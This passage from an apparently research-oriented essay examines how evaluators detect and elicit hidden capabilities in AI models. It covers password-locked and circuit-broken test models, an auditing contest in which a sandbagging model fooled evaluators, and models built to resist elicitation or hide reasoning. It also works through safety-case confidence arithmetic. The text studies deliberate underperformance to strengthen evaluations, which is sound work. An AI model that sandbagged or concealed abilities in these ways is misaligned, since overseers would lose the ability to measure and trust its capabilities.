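The team also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the team trained it on the best 64 from each round. The method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and explaining errors if the locked model's initial answers were reasonable. It worked less well on maths because a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never found a correct solution that training could reinforce. A flat reinforcement-learning curve is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the evaluator also reports how often the model succeeded early in training.

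Greenblatt and colleagues did not test larger token budgets. But a locked model that closely imitates a weak one would presumably stop improving at the same token budget as the weak one, so its performance could level off and mislead evaluators about its hidden capability.

### The Elicitation Game and two retests

Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs without changing its weights. It tested these methods on password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, a harder variety whose further training also disrupts their internal activity when the password is missing. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King's *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but steering failed. Only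 fine-tuning worked for generating code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues showed that steering had failed because of how it was done. The earlier method added to the model's activations along a chosen direction, while theirs sets the activations along that direction to the value they have when the model answers honestly. They tested it on three of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 94% and 99% of the hidden performance in two versions of Mistral-7B, and 44% in Gemma-2-9B.

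In one small model, Le and colleagues gradually moved the setting from its locked value to its honest value. Accuracy stayed low for roughly the first half of the range, rose steeply at about 60%, and then levelled off near the honest score. An evaluator who stopped halfway would have reported a flat curve and missed almost all of the hidden ability, which appeared just after that point.

The method is less useful to an evaluator than one would expect from those recovery rates, because it needs examples of the model behaving honestly. Le and colleagues used the password to get these examples. An evaluator might manage with a few answers known to be honest, but would first have to find them. None of the fixed edits that Le and colleagues tried on a circuit-broken model restored coherent answers.

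*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider comparison on Mistral models of the same two kinds. The paper's own method trains only a small set of attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the text. The table gives accuracy rather than the share of hidden ability recovered. "Instruct" models, unlike "base" models, have been trained as assistants.

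| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

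On the password-locked models, full fine-tuning did far worse than two simple prompting methods. This seems to contradict the earlier advice, but the amount of data probably explains the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main experiments, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred on multiple-choice questions. If evaluators report only that they fine-tuned the model, readers can't tell whether they used a handful of demonstrations or hundreds.

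The last column shows how a stable ablation can mislead. Two prompting methods and full fine-tuning all scored between 25% and 29%, close to chance on four-option questions. With only those three rows, an evaluator could have made a seemingly strong case that the model lacked the knowledge, but training selected heads reached 39%. Niyigaba and colleagues describe circuit-breaking as an extra step applied to a password-locked model, and the password-locked instruct model reached 52%. The true figure may therefore be higher than 39%, unless the extra training destroyed some of the knowledge.

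Some elicitation methods lowered the score. In a separate test, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to underperform on MMLU. Adding five correctly answered examples to the prompt cut its accuracy from 24% to 16%, while fine-tuning on four demonstrations raised it to 68%. Single training runs were also unreliable. On a set of school science questions, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B averaged 77% over five runs with a standard deviation of 32 points, so an evaluator who did only one run could have concluded that training didn't help.

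### A diligent team that trusted the wrong model

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the AI Security Institute and its partners tested people as well as methods. A red team of three or four prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size did the elicitation and had to work out which models were hiding abilities.

Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar imitated an 8-billion-parameter model on many kinds of task, and Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three had no hidden capabilities, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The third, Yew, was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger.

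The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each model that was hiding something and at most 50% to each of the others.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate before training | After training |
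|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid abilities on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid hacking ability | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Hid nothing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Hid nothing | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Hid nothing | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team had judged only Oak correctly. It suspected all three models with no hidden capability, and wrote that Cedar, which had the most hidden capability, was the only model it was confident should be deployed. The winning rule probably encouraged exaggerated probabilities, but it doesn't explain the choice of Cedar. An evaluation report based on these specialists' 160 hours of honest work would have cleared Cedar.

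A prompt ablation would have supported that mistake. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Cedar's scores rose less than Yew's and less than those of a small reference model that the team knew was not hiding any capability. Cedar appeared to be performing at its full ability already, because it had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers closely enough to make the same kinds of errors.

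The blue team had one good piece of evidence. Its probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, gave consistently high readings on Cedar. But the team couldn't tell whether the probes were measuring the right thing, and double negatives had also triggered high readings in other models, so the team gave this evidence little weight.

The team changed its mind about Cedar after training it on a single correct demonstration, which raised its scores to the password level or higher on the tasks where the team used this method. The team had no time to do the same for Oak on hacking exercises. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking, and wrongly lowered its estimate. Later analysis found that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Training a model on neighbouring tasks can therefore fail to reveal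 a single hidden ability.

The password had raised Oak's score on those exercises by only 13 points, so training raised it by far more than the lock had lowered it. Training may have taught Oak something new or brought out ability that the password didn't. Either way, a model can score higher than it does with the password, so a procedure that recovers 100% of the ability the lock hid may still leave the model short of its best.

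Taylor and colleagues found that training Cedar and Oak to stop refusing requests did not raise their scores, although refusals fell almost to zero. A low score from a helpful-only version of a model therefore doesn't rule out less obvious kinds of underperformance. Some earlier studies did recover hidden abilities with this kind of training, perhaps because their training examples were closer to the tests.

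The false alarms matter less for estimating an upper bound than for detecting deception. One demonstration also raised Baobab's score on hard science questions by 10 points, which strengthened the team's false suspicion. An evaluator who only wants to know the highest achievable score could record the higher result without deciding why the earlier one was lower. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now, and advise developers to train on the task being tested whether or not they suspect deception.

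### Models that are harder to unlock

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that unlocking a test model proves little if a few rounds of prompting would have unlocked it. They say a test model should withhold only what a weaker overseer would also miss, keep withholding it when evaluators try to elicit it, and demonstrably still have the knowledge.

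Finke and colleagues' own model looks for security flaws in short programs. It names the flaws that a smaller model can find and omits harder ones. They report that it withstood ten rounds of questioning by another model, and that it partly resisted further training, more than most earlier designs did. To check that it hadn't lost the ability to find the harder flaws, they looked for the correct flaw in its private reasoning, which the questioner couldn't see.

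A model like this would get past one of the checks in METR's guidelines, which treat a low success rate on easy tasks as a sign of poor elicitation. Because it does well on easy tasks and fails as they get harder, it would look to the evaluator like an honest model with limited ability.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that some models can be made to resist elicitation that uses reinforcement learning, while still performing well on related tasks.

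### Whether planted concealment is a fair test

Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to ordinary models, partly because planted concealment may be too easy to remove. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, whereas a model that underperforms strategically might do so in complicated ways and adapt when evaluators change their methods. Most of Greenblatt and colleagues' models had also been trained to imitate a separate, task-tuned model when given the password, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to elicit.

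They tested part of this worry with very small models that learned a toy task. Models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, but the numbers were still small. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports another sign that the locks are loose. Its method inserts a stored piece of context containing the password, and a wrong password in the same format recovered the ability just as fully.

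Planted concealment can also be harder to deal with than concealment that arises without deliberate training. Cedar was trained when and how to underperform. A model without such training may have to work this out in writing as it answers, where an evaluator could read it. Taylor and colleagues think that current models would probably not sandbag undetectably without such training, although they can't be sure.

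Most low scores probably come from a missing tool, a poor prompt or too little time rather than from concealment. These cases are easier in one way, because nothing in the model suppresses the capability and a sensible prompt may be enough. But nobody has trained the missing behaviour into the model, so one demonstration may not bring it out. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about ordinary under-elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging.

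The training that plants a behaviour can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied tools meant to read a model's planted behaviour from its internal activity. They retrained 80 published test models with a gentler method and found that one such tool improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. They didn't study capability elicitation, but such damage could also distort tests of elicitation procedures, for example by making a good procedure look poor.

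These objections don't all bias the results in the same direction, so evaluators can't correct for them with a simple rule, such as assuming that real concealment is twice as hard to remove. The failures in these experiments generalise to ordinary evaluations better than the successes do. Bad demonstrations, too few training examples and untested neighbouring tasks misled evaluators when the ability was certainly present, and ordinary evaluations have the same weaknesses.

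### Calibrating an elicitation procedure

An evaluator can use locked models to measure an elicitation procedure's error rate before relying on it, as METR has suggested. The locked model should be similar in size and type to the model to be evaluated, and should score above the threshold with the password and below it without the password. A developer could also take a copy of its new model and lock a harmless ability that the model has already shown, such as ordinary programming.

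The elicitation team then receives the locked models with the time, tools and access it will have in the real evaluation. The set should also include some models that are simply weak, because the team shouldn't know which ones are locked. For each model, the team submits its best score and says whether it would claim that elicitation was sufficient. Afterwards the organisers reveal the scores the locked models get with the password. They also need to confirm that locking hasn't destroyed the ability, or they will blame the team for failing to find an ability the model no longer has.

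The important comparison is between the remaining gap and the margin in the real evaluation. The hypothetical hacking model from earlier sections has a margin of 20 points. Suppose the team ends up 4, 6, 9 and 25 points below the password score on four locked models. The average gap is 11 points, which is within the margin, but the gap on one of the four models exceeds it. The organisers should therefore report how often the gap exceeds the margin, rather than the average gap or the average share recovered.

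Estimating an error rate reliably requires many models. If a team succeeds on all ten of ten locked models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure rate is still 26%. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence level would take 59 successes in a row. Taylor and colleagues' final game had two locked models and one blue team, and they say it can't support statistical guarantees.

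The choice of lock matters as much as the number of locks. Before the main contest, the same blue team played a trial game against simpler models. It missed one of the two sandbaggers but raised no false alarms, so it judged four models out of five correctly. Against the harder models in the main contest, it judged only one in five correctly before it could train them. If the organisers had stopped after the trial, they would have greatly overestimated the team.

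A pass shows that the procedure can remove this kind of lock, on this kind of task, with this level of access. It is weak evidence that the scaffold and tools are adequate, because the organisers normally measure the password score in the same set-up that the team uses. A harness that discards the model's reasoning between steps would lower both the password score and the team's score, so the team could recover 100% of the planted ability and still be far below what the model would do in a better harness.

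If the team succeeded with expert demonstrations, the result doesn't cover dangerous tasks for which no expert can write them. And if the real model might resist training, success on a model that doesn't resist is weak evidence that the same methods would work on the real one.

Failure is easier to interpret than success. If a team can't recover an ability that the organisers have confirmed the model still has, then a new model's low score on a similar task, obtained by the same team with the same procedure, is poor evidence that the new model lacks the ability. The developer should then improve the procedure or widen the safety margin before relying on the result.

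## How much the arguments prove together

### Where a safety case relies on elicitation

A developer that uses a low score to justify releasing a model has to connect that score to a claim about harm. In a safety case, the developer divides the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims, until each is specific enough to support with evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for safety cases about hacking. The template is an inability argument, which is an argument that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

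The template starts from the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To support this, the developer argues, among other things, that the model could not help someone with some technical skill but little security knowledge attack critical infrastructure as well as a junior security professional could. The developer tests this with capture-the-flag exercises and sets the threshold by how well each kind of person does on them. A score below the threshold supports the case only if the evaluators also elicited as much of the model's ability as the risk in question requires.

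Goemans and colleagues divide this condition in two. The model must not have sandbagged, and the evaluators must have avoided "prosaic underelicitation", which means eliciting less than the attacker foreseeably could. The effort required therefore depends on the attacker. The low-skilled attacker in their example has up to $1,000 and several weeks, while a well-resourced state may spend between $10 million and $1 billion over years. Their template also needs a third claim, that nothing else lowered the score, which they assume without evidence.

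The template lists several kinds of evidence of adequate effort, including a documented process that someone independent has reviewed, adherence to guidelines such as METR's, fine-tuning, audits of the developer's management, and monitoring of public leaderboards for better techniques. Its three defeaters are that outsiders may keep their improvements secret, attackers may have better training data than the evaluators, and a scheming model might get through fine-tuning without revealing its ability. None of these defeaters covers a diligent team that uses a faulty scaffold, like the one that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

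*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) argues that any inability argument has to assume three things about the evaluators. They thought of every relevant ability, they tested each one with realistic tasks, and they elicited performance close to the model's ceiling or, failing that, can extrapolate to the ceiling from the scores they have.

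To rule out sandbagging, a developer can argue that the model is incapable of it, that monitoring would have caught it, or that training prevented it. Balesni and colleagues point out that the first argument doesn't work when the evaluation tests the abilities that sandbagging requires. Monitoring the model's written reasoning fails if the model can conceal its reasoning. Training can fail even if the model doesn't resist it. For example, if all the demonstrations solve physics problems with algebra, the model becomes less likely to try writing a simulation, even when it would have done better that way.

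Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish such assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They think development of a high-risk system should stop if the experts find the justification inadequate. Under this rule, a developer using the hacking template would have to give evidence for the third claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, states that evaluations can show when a model reaches a threshold "as long as sufficient capability elicitation is done". A developer relying on that statement would have to argue that its own elicitation was sufficient.

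Engineers from older safety-critical fields make a more basic criticism. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that safety cases for advanced AI treat a system as safe because its developer can't find problems at deployment. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers reduced its hazards throughout its design, and testing is only one step in the argument. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case just confirms what the company already wanted to do. They criticise the hacking template for attaching evidence directly to its claim about novel attacks, without an argument to connect them. A developer could make the same mistake with elicitation by citing a management audit as direct evidence of how high the model can score.

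The complaint is fair, but a design record can't replace elicitation, because nobody designs a model's individual abilities and developers often learn of them only by testing. A design record can still change how likely a hidden ability seems before the test. For example, if a developer removed hacking material from the training data, an evaluator has some reason to think a hidden hacking ability is less likely.

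### What one argument is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that more elicitation would take a model past the threshold, then plots the score against tokens and gets a flat curve. How much this should change the estimate depends on how often a flat curve would appear if the model would pass the threshold with more elicitation, and how often if it would not. Say it would appear 90% of the time if the model would not pass, and half the time if it would, because of early stopping, lost context and similar faults.

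Out of 1,000 such models, 300 could cross the threshold, and 150 of those would give a flat curve. The other 700 could not, and 630 of those would give one. Among the 780 models with flat curves, 150 are dangerous, so the estimate falls from 30% to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.78 ≈ 19%.

The flat curve is modest evidence because dangerous models produce it so often. If they produced it 80% of the time, the estimate would fall only to 28%. Most of the dispute in a real case will be about how often dangerous models produce a flat curve. Evaluators can measure this rate directly only by running their procedure on models with a known hidden ability. Cedar, the password-locked model that its evaluators were ready to clear, shows that the rate can be high.

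Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* against confusing high final confidence with strong evidence. An evaluator who started with only a 3% suspicion would end below 2% after seeing the same flat curve, but would have had almost all of that confidence before anyone ran the test. A developer should therefore report the estimate before and after each argument, so that readers who started with more suspicion can work out their own result.

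### When four arguments count as one

Suppose the ablations, the elicitation team's record and the guideline statement each favour the developer as strongly as the flat curve does. If the four results are independent, the estimate falls from 30% to 19%, then to 12%, 7% and 4%. Independence here means that if we already knew whether the model could cross the threshold, learning one result would not help us predict the others.

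If a single hidden fault decides all four results, they will always agree. The first one lowers the estimate to 19%, and the other three leave it there. Barrett, Fox and colleagues give a formula, taken from earlier work on safety assurance, that covers both cases. Let *C* be the claim that more effort would not cross the threshold, and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be two pieces of evidence for it. The second multiplies confidence in the claim by

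P(*C* | *E*₁, *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C*, *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁).

The second piece of evidence helps most when we would expect it, given the first, only if the claim were true. When the two pieces always agree, both terms on the right equal 1, and the second doesn't change our confidence in the claim.

Real arguments usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose one blind spot makes all four arguments look favourable in some share of the dangerous cases. In the rest, the arguments fail independently, at a rate that leaves each argument's individual strength unchanged.

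| Share of dangerous cases hidden by the common blind spot | Chance that all four arguments look favourable in a dangerous case | Estimate after all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 4% |
| One in ten | 14% | 8% |
| Three in ten | 30% | 17% |

The final estimate doubles if a blind spot accounts for only one in ten dangerous cases. If it accounts for three in ten, it cancels most of what the last three arguments seemed to add.

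The four arguments are most likely to fail together because they share staff. If the people who built the scaffold also chose the ablations, made up the elicitation team and sorted the failures under the guidelines, an idea that never occurred to them is missing from all four arguments. A fault in a shared scaffold can also affect all four. For example, a fault that discards the model's reasoning flattens the curve, lowers every row of the ablation table and looks to the team like a real limit of the model. All four can also be wrong if the task set has no tasks just beyond the model's current reach, because the score then can't show any improvement. A lack of access, such as being unable to fine-tune the model, also limits all four.

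Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found this kind of dependence in a published safety case, Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. After about four person-months of review, they concluded in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that its tests of stealth were "less independent than the raw count suggests". The results moderately supported the claim that the model was poor at those particular tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in deployment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises a similar problem in a case adapted from DeepMind's, where two inability claims rely on the same method of proxy testing.

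As in the worked example, the reviewers of DeepMind's case asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words rather than numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the evidence too interdependent for point estimates. This caution is common. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and one had a positive view. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording doubts about such cases, notes that people can manipulate the numbers to create an illusion of rigour.

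A developer shouldn't present the 4% or the 17% as a measured risk. The arithmetic is useful for comparing options, such as adding a fifth argument or checking the first four. It also shows how demanding a complete safety case is. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that 95% confidence in one fragment of an expanded hacking case required 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, because all seven had to hold. Four independent arguments about elicitation would leave a 4% doubt on that point alone, which is most of a 5% allowance for doubt.

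### One evaluation from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to sell access to the hacking model through its own servers for six months, without letting customers fine-tune it. The developer assumes the attacker is a criminal group that could use a hundred times as many tokens on each target as the evaluator did. With refusals switched off, the model solves 120 of 400 tasks (30%), which is below the threshold of 50%.

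The score rose from 29% to 30% as the budget doubled from 5 million to 10 million tokens, because four runs succeeded in the second half of the budget. At 95% confidence, the true rate of these late successes could be as high as about 2.3%, or 7.6 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. If that trend continued, a hundredfold budget would add about 15 points and bring the score to 45%. The curve supports the claim, but only by a small margin. However, according to the logs, the agent in most failed runs submitted a wrong answer long before it reached the cap.

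The team tried eight changes to the prompts and tools. The best added 3 points, with an upper limit of about 8, well within the 20-point margin. All eight versions used the team's own scaffold, which ends a run as soon as the agent submits an answer.

Five engineers worked on elicitation for six weeks and found nothing that helped in the last two weeks. That is better evidence that the effort was sufficient than a gain on the final day would have been. But the same engineers wrote the scaffold, and nobody outside the group tried to beat their score.

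The developer also states that the team followed METR's 2024 guidelines. Of the 280 failures, the team classed 90 as real limits of the model because the agent had guessed without checking. In METR's patching experiment, four out of ten such runs succeeded once the agent avoided the mistake. At that rate, 36 of the 90 would succeed and the score would be 39%. If all 90 counted as successes, the score would be 52.5%, above the threshold.

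| Argument | Strongest defeater | Cheapest next test |
|---|---|---|
| Flat curve | Agents stopped before using their budget | Tell the agent to continue in 40 failed runs |
| Ablation table | Every version used the same scaffold | Run the developer's product scaffold on 100 tasks |
| Team record | No outsider tried to beat the score | Pay one outsider for a week, with a bonus for a higher score |
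| Guideline statement | The team may have misclassified 90 failures | Have a second reviewer patch and resume 20 of those runs |

The scaffold accepts the agent's first answer, which weakens all four arguments. The curve flattened because an agent that has stopped can't use a larger budget. The same rule cut runs short in every version the team compared, and the engineers who wrote it saw the resulting failures as limits of the model. An evaluator who treated the four arguments as independent would estimate a 4% chance that the model would cross the threshold with more effort. If this one fault could account for three dangerous cases in ten, the better estimate is 17%.

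The developer can test the fault directly by changing the scaffold so that it returns the first answer and asks the agent to check it. Suppose this test would expose a hidden ability of this kind four times in five and raise a false alarm one time in twenty. If the score doesn't jump, the estimate falls from 17% to about 4%, the same as with four fully independent arguments. A fifth argument with the same blind spot would have left the estimate at 17%.

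Now suppose the score does jump, and a rerun on all 400 tasks gives 38%. The model is still below the threshold, but the old curve and ablation table describe a set-up the developer no longer uses, so it has to redo both. If the new curve allows for the same 15 points of growth, the group with the hundredfold budget could reach 53%. The developer can no longer claim that elicitation was sufficient against that group. It could test the larger budget directly, limit how many tokens a customer can use, or add safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold.

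Safeguards can reduce how much the elicitation argument has to prove. In a control argument, the developer claims that its safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* says that many defeaters that would invalidate an inability argument on its own matter less when the case rests mainly on control measures. Elicitation is still needed to find out whether a capable model or a determined customer can get around the safeguards.

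### Safety margins

A developer that can't show its score is close to the maximum can set an alarm below the threshold and act before the score becomes dangerous. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds for the defeaters that testing can't remove, such as secret improvements and better training data. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to test both at the critical level and within a certain margin of it, so that they notice when a model is approaching that level. For the hacking model, an alarm at 35% would leave a buffer of 15 points.

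A buffer makes the sufficiency claim easier to defend. With a 15-point buffer, the developer no longer has to show that its evaluators found the best possible score, but it still needs evidence that they came within 15 points of it.

The most direct evidence would be a record of how much later teams improved on earlier evaluations. Suppose later teams have retried nine comparable evaluations, and the largest gain was 14 points. If the new evaluation is no different in kind from those nine, the gain from retrying it is as likely as any other to be the largest of the ten, so there is a one-in-ten chance that it exceeds 14 points. Lowering that chance to one in twenty would take a record of 19 retried evaluations. Published retests are a poor sample because failed attempts are less likely to appear, but they show that a small safety margin can be far too small. One retest raised GPT-4 Turbo's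 score on a set of buffer overflow tests from a published 5% to 100%.

Developers also use margins to cover models they haven't built yet. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds so that if a model stays below one, models developed before the next regular test should stay below the critical level. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can justify such an assumption, because no method predicts how much more training a model needs to go from early signs of a dangerous ability to the ability itself. The signs and the ability might even appear together. A margin that was large enough for one model can therefore be too small for the next.

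Larger buffers also hold back more harmless models. An alarm threshold of 20% would hold back many, and once models routinely exceed it, the developer has to either raise it or find a different argument for safety. Buffers work best while models are still clearly weak, which is also when elicitation errors do the least harm.

### Claims that expire

No buffer or amount of testing can rule out that someone will invent an elicitation method the evaluators don't know about. Barnett and Thiergart list unknown elicitation methods as one way an evaluation can fail. If a claim of sufficient elicitation had to cover every possible method, it would never be justified.

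A release decision needs less than that. The developer only has to decide whether a particular group of people, with a particular kind of access, could get past the threshold before the next tests. The hacking template's standard, which is what the attacker could foreseeably do, is similar. A method that appears in two years doesn't falsify a claim about the next three months, provided the developer stops relying on the claim after that.

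Evaluators can use the margin and the pace of progress to set an expiry date for the claim. Suppose that 6 points of the hacking model's margin remain after allowing for the attacker's budget and for measurement error, and that new public scaffolds have been adding about 2 points a month on similar tasks. The claim should last at most three months. Because progress is uneven, it should also expire immediately if anyone publishes a technique that adds 6 points to a comparable model.

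Goemans and colleagues and the reviewers of DeepMind's case both want the safety case to include such conditions. Goemans and colleagues' template has protocols for revising the case when circumstances change and for taking the model offline in an emergency. The reviewers ask developers to justify how long a case remains valid and explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Balesni and colleagues suggest repeating evaluations at regular steps in general capability, so that a larger model scoring no better than a smaller one prompts a search for sandbagging.

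Written reasons keep a renewal from being a formality, because they give the reviewer something to check. *Defeater Cards* asks developers to record why they dismissed each defeater and what they assumed. If the developer of the hacking model dismissed the risk of larger budgets because tokens were expensive, a reviewer three months later can check whether the price has fallen.

Expiry works only if the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once the weights are public. A developer that keeps the weights private can withdraw it but has a strong incentive not to, which Goemans and colleagues list as a separate defeater. A fixed expiry date helps because the developer then has to produce new evidence to keep selling the model. Without one, somebody else has to prove that the old evidence has failed.

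The reply is also weaker for harm a model might cause by itself. A criminal group has a limited budget and must wait for others to publish better methods, but a model that is holding back could use its full ability at any time. The developer therefore cannot assume that the harm will stay out of reach until a certain date. It needs evidence that the model used its full ability in the tests, or safeguards that would work even if it did not.
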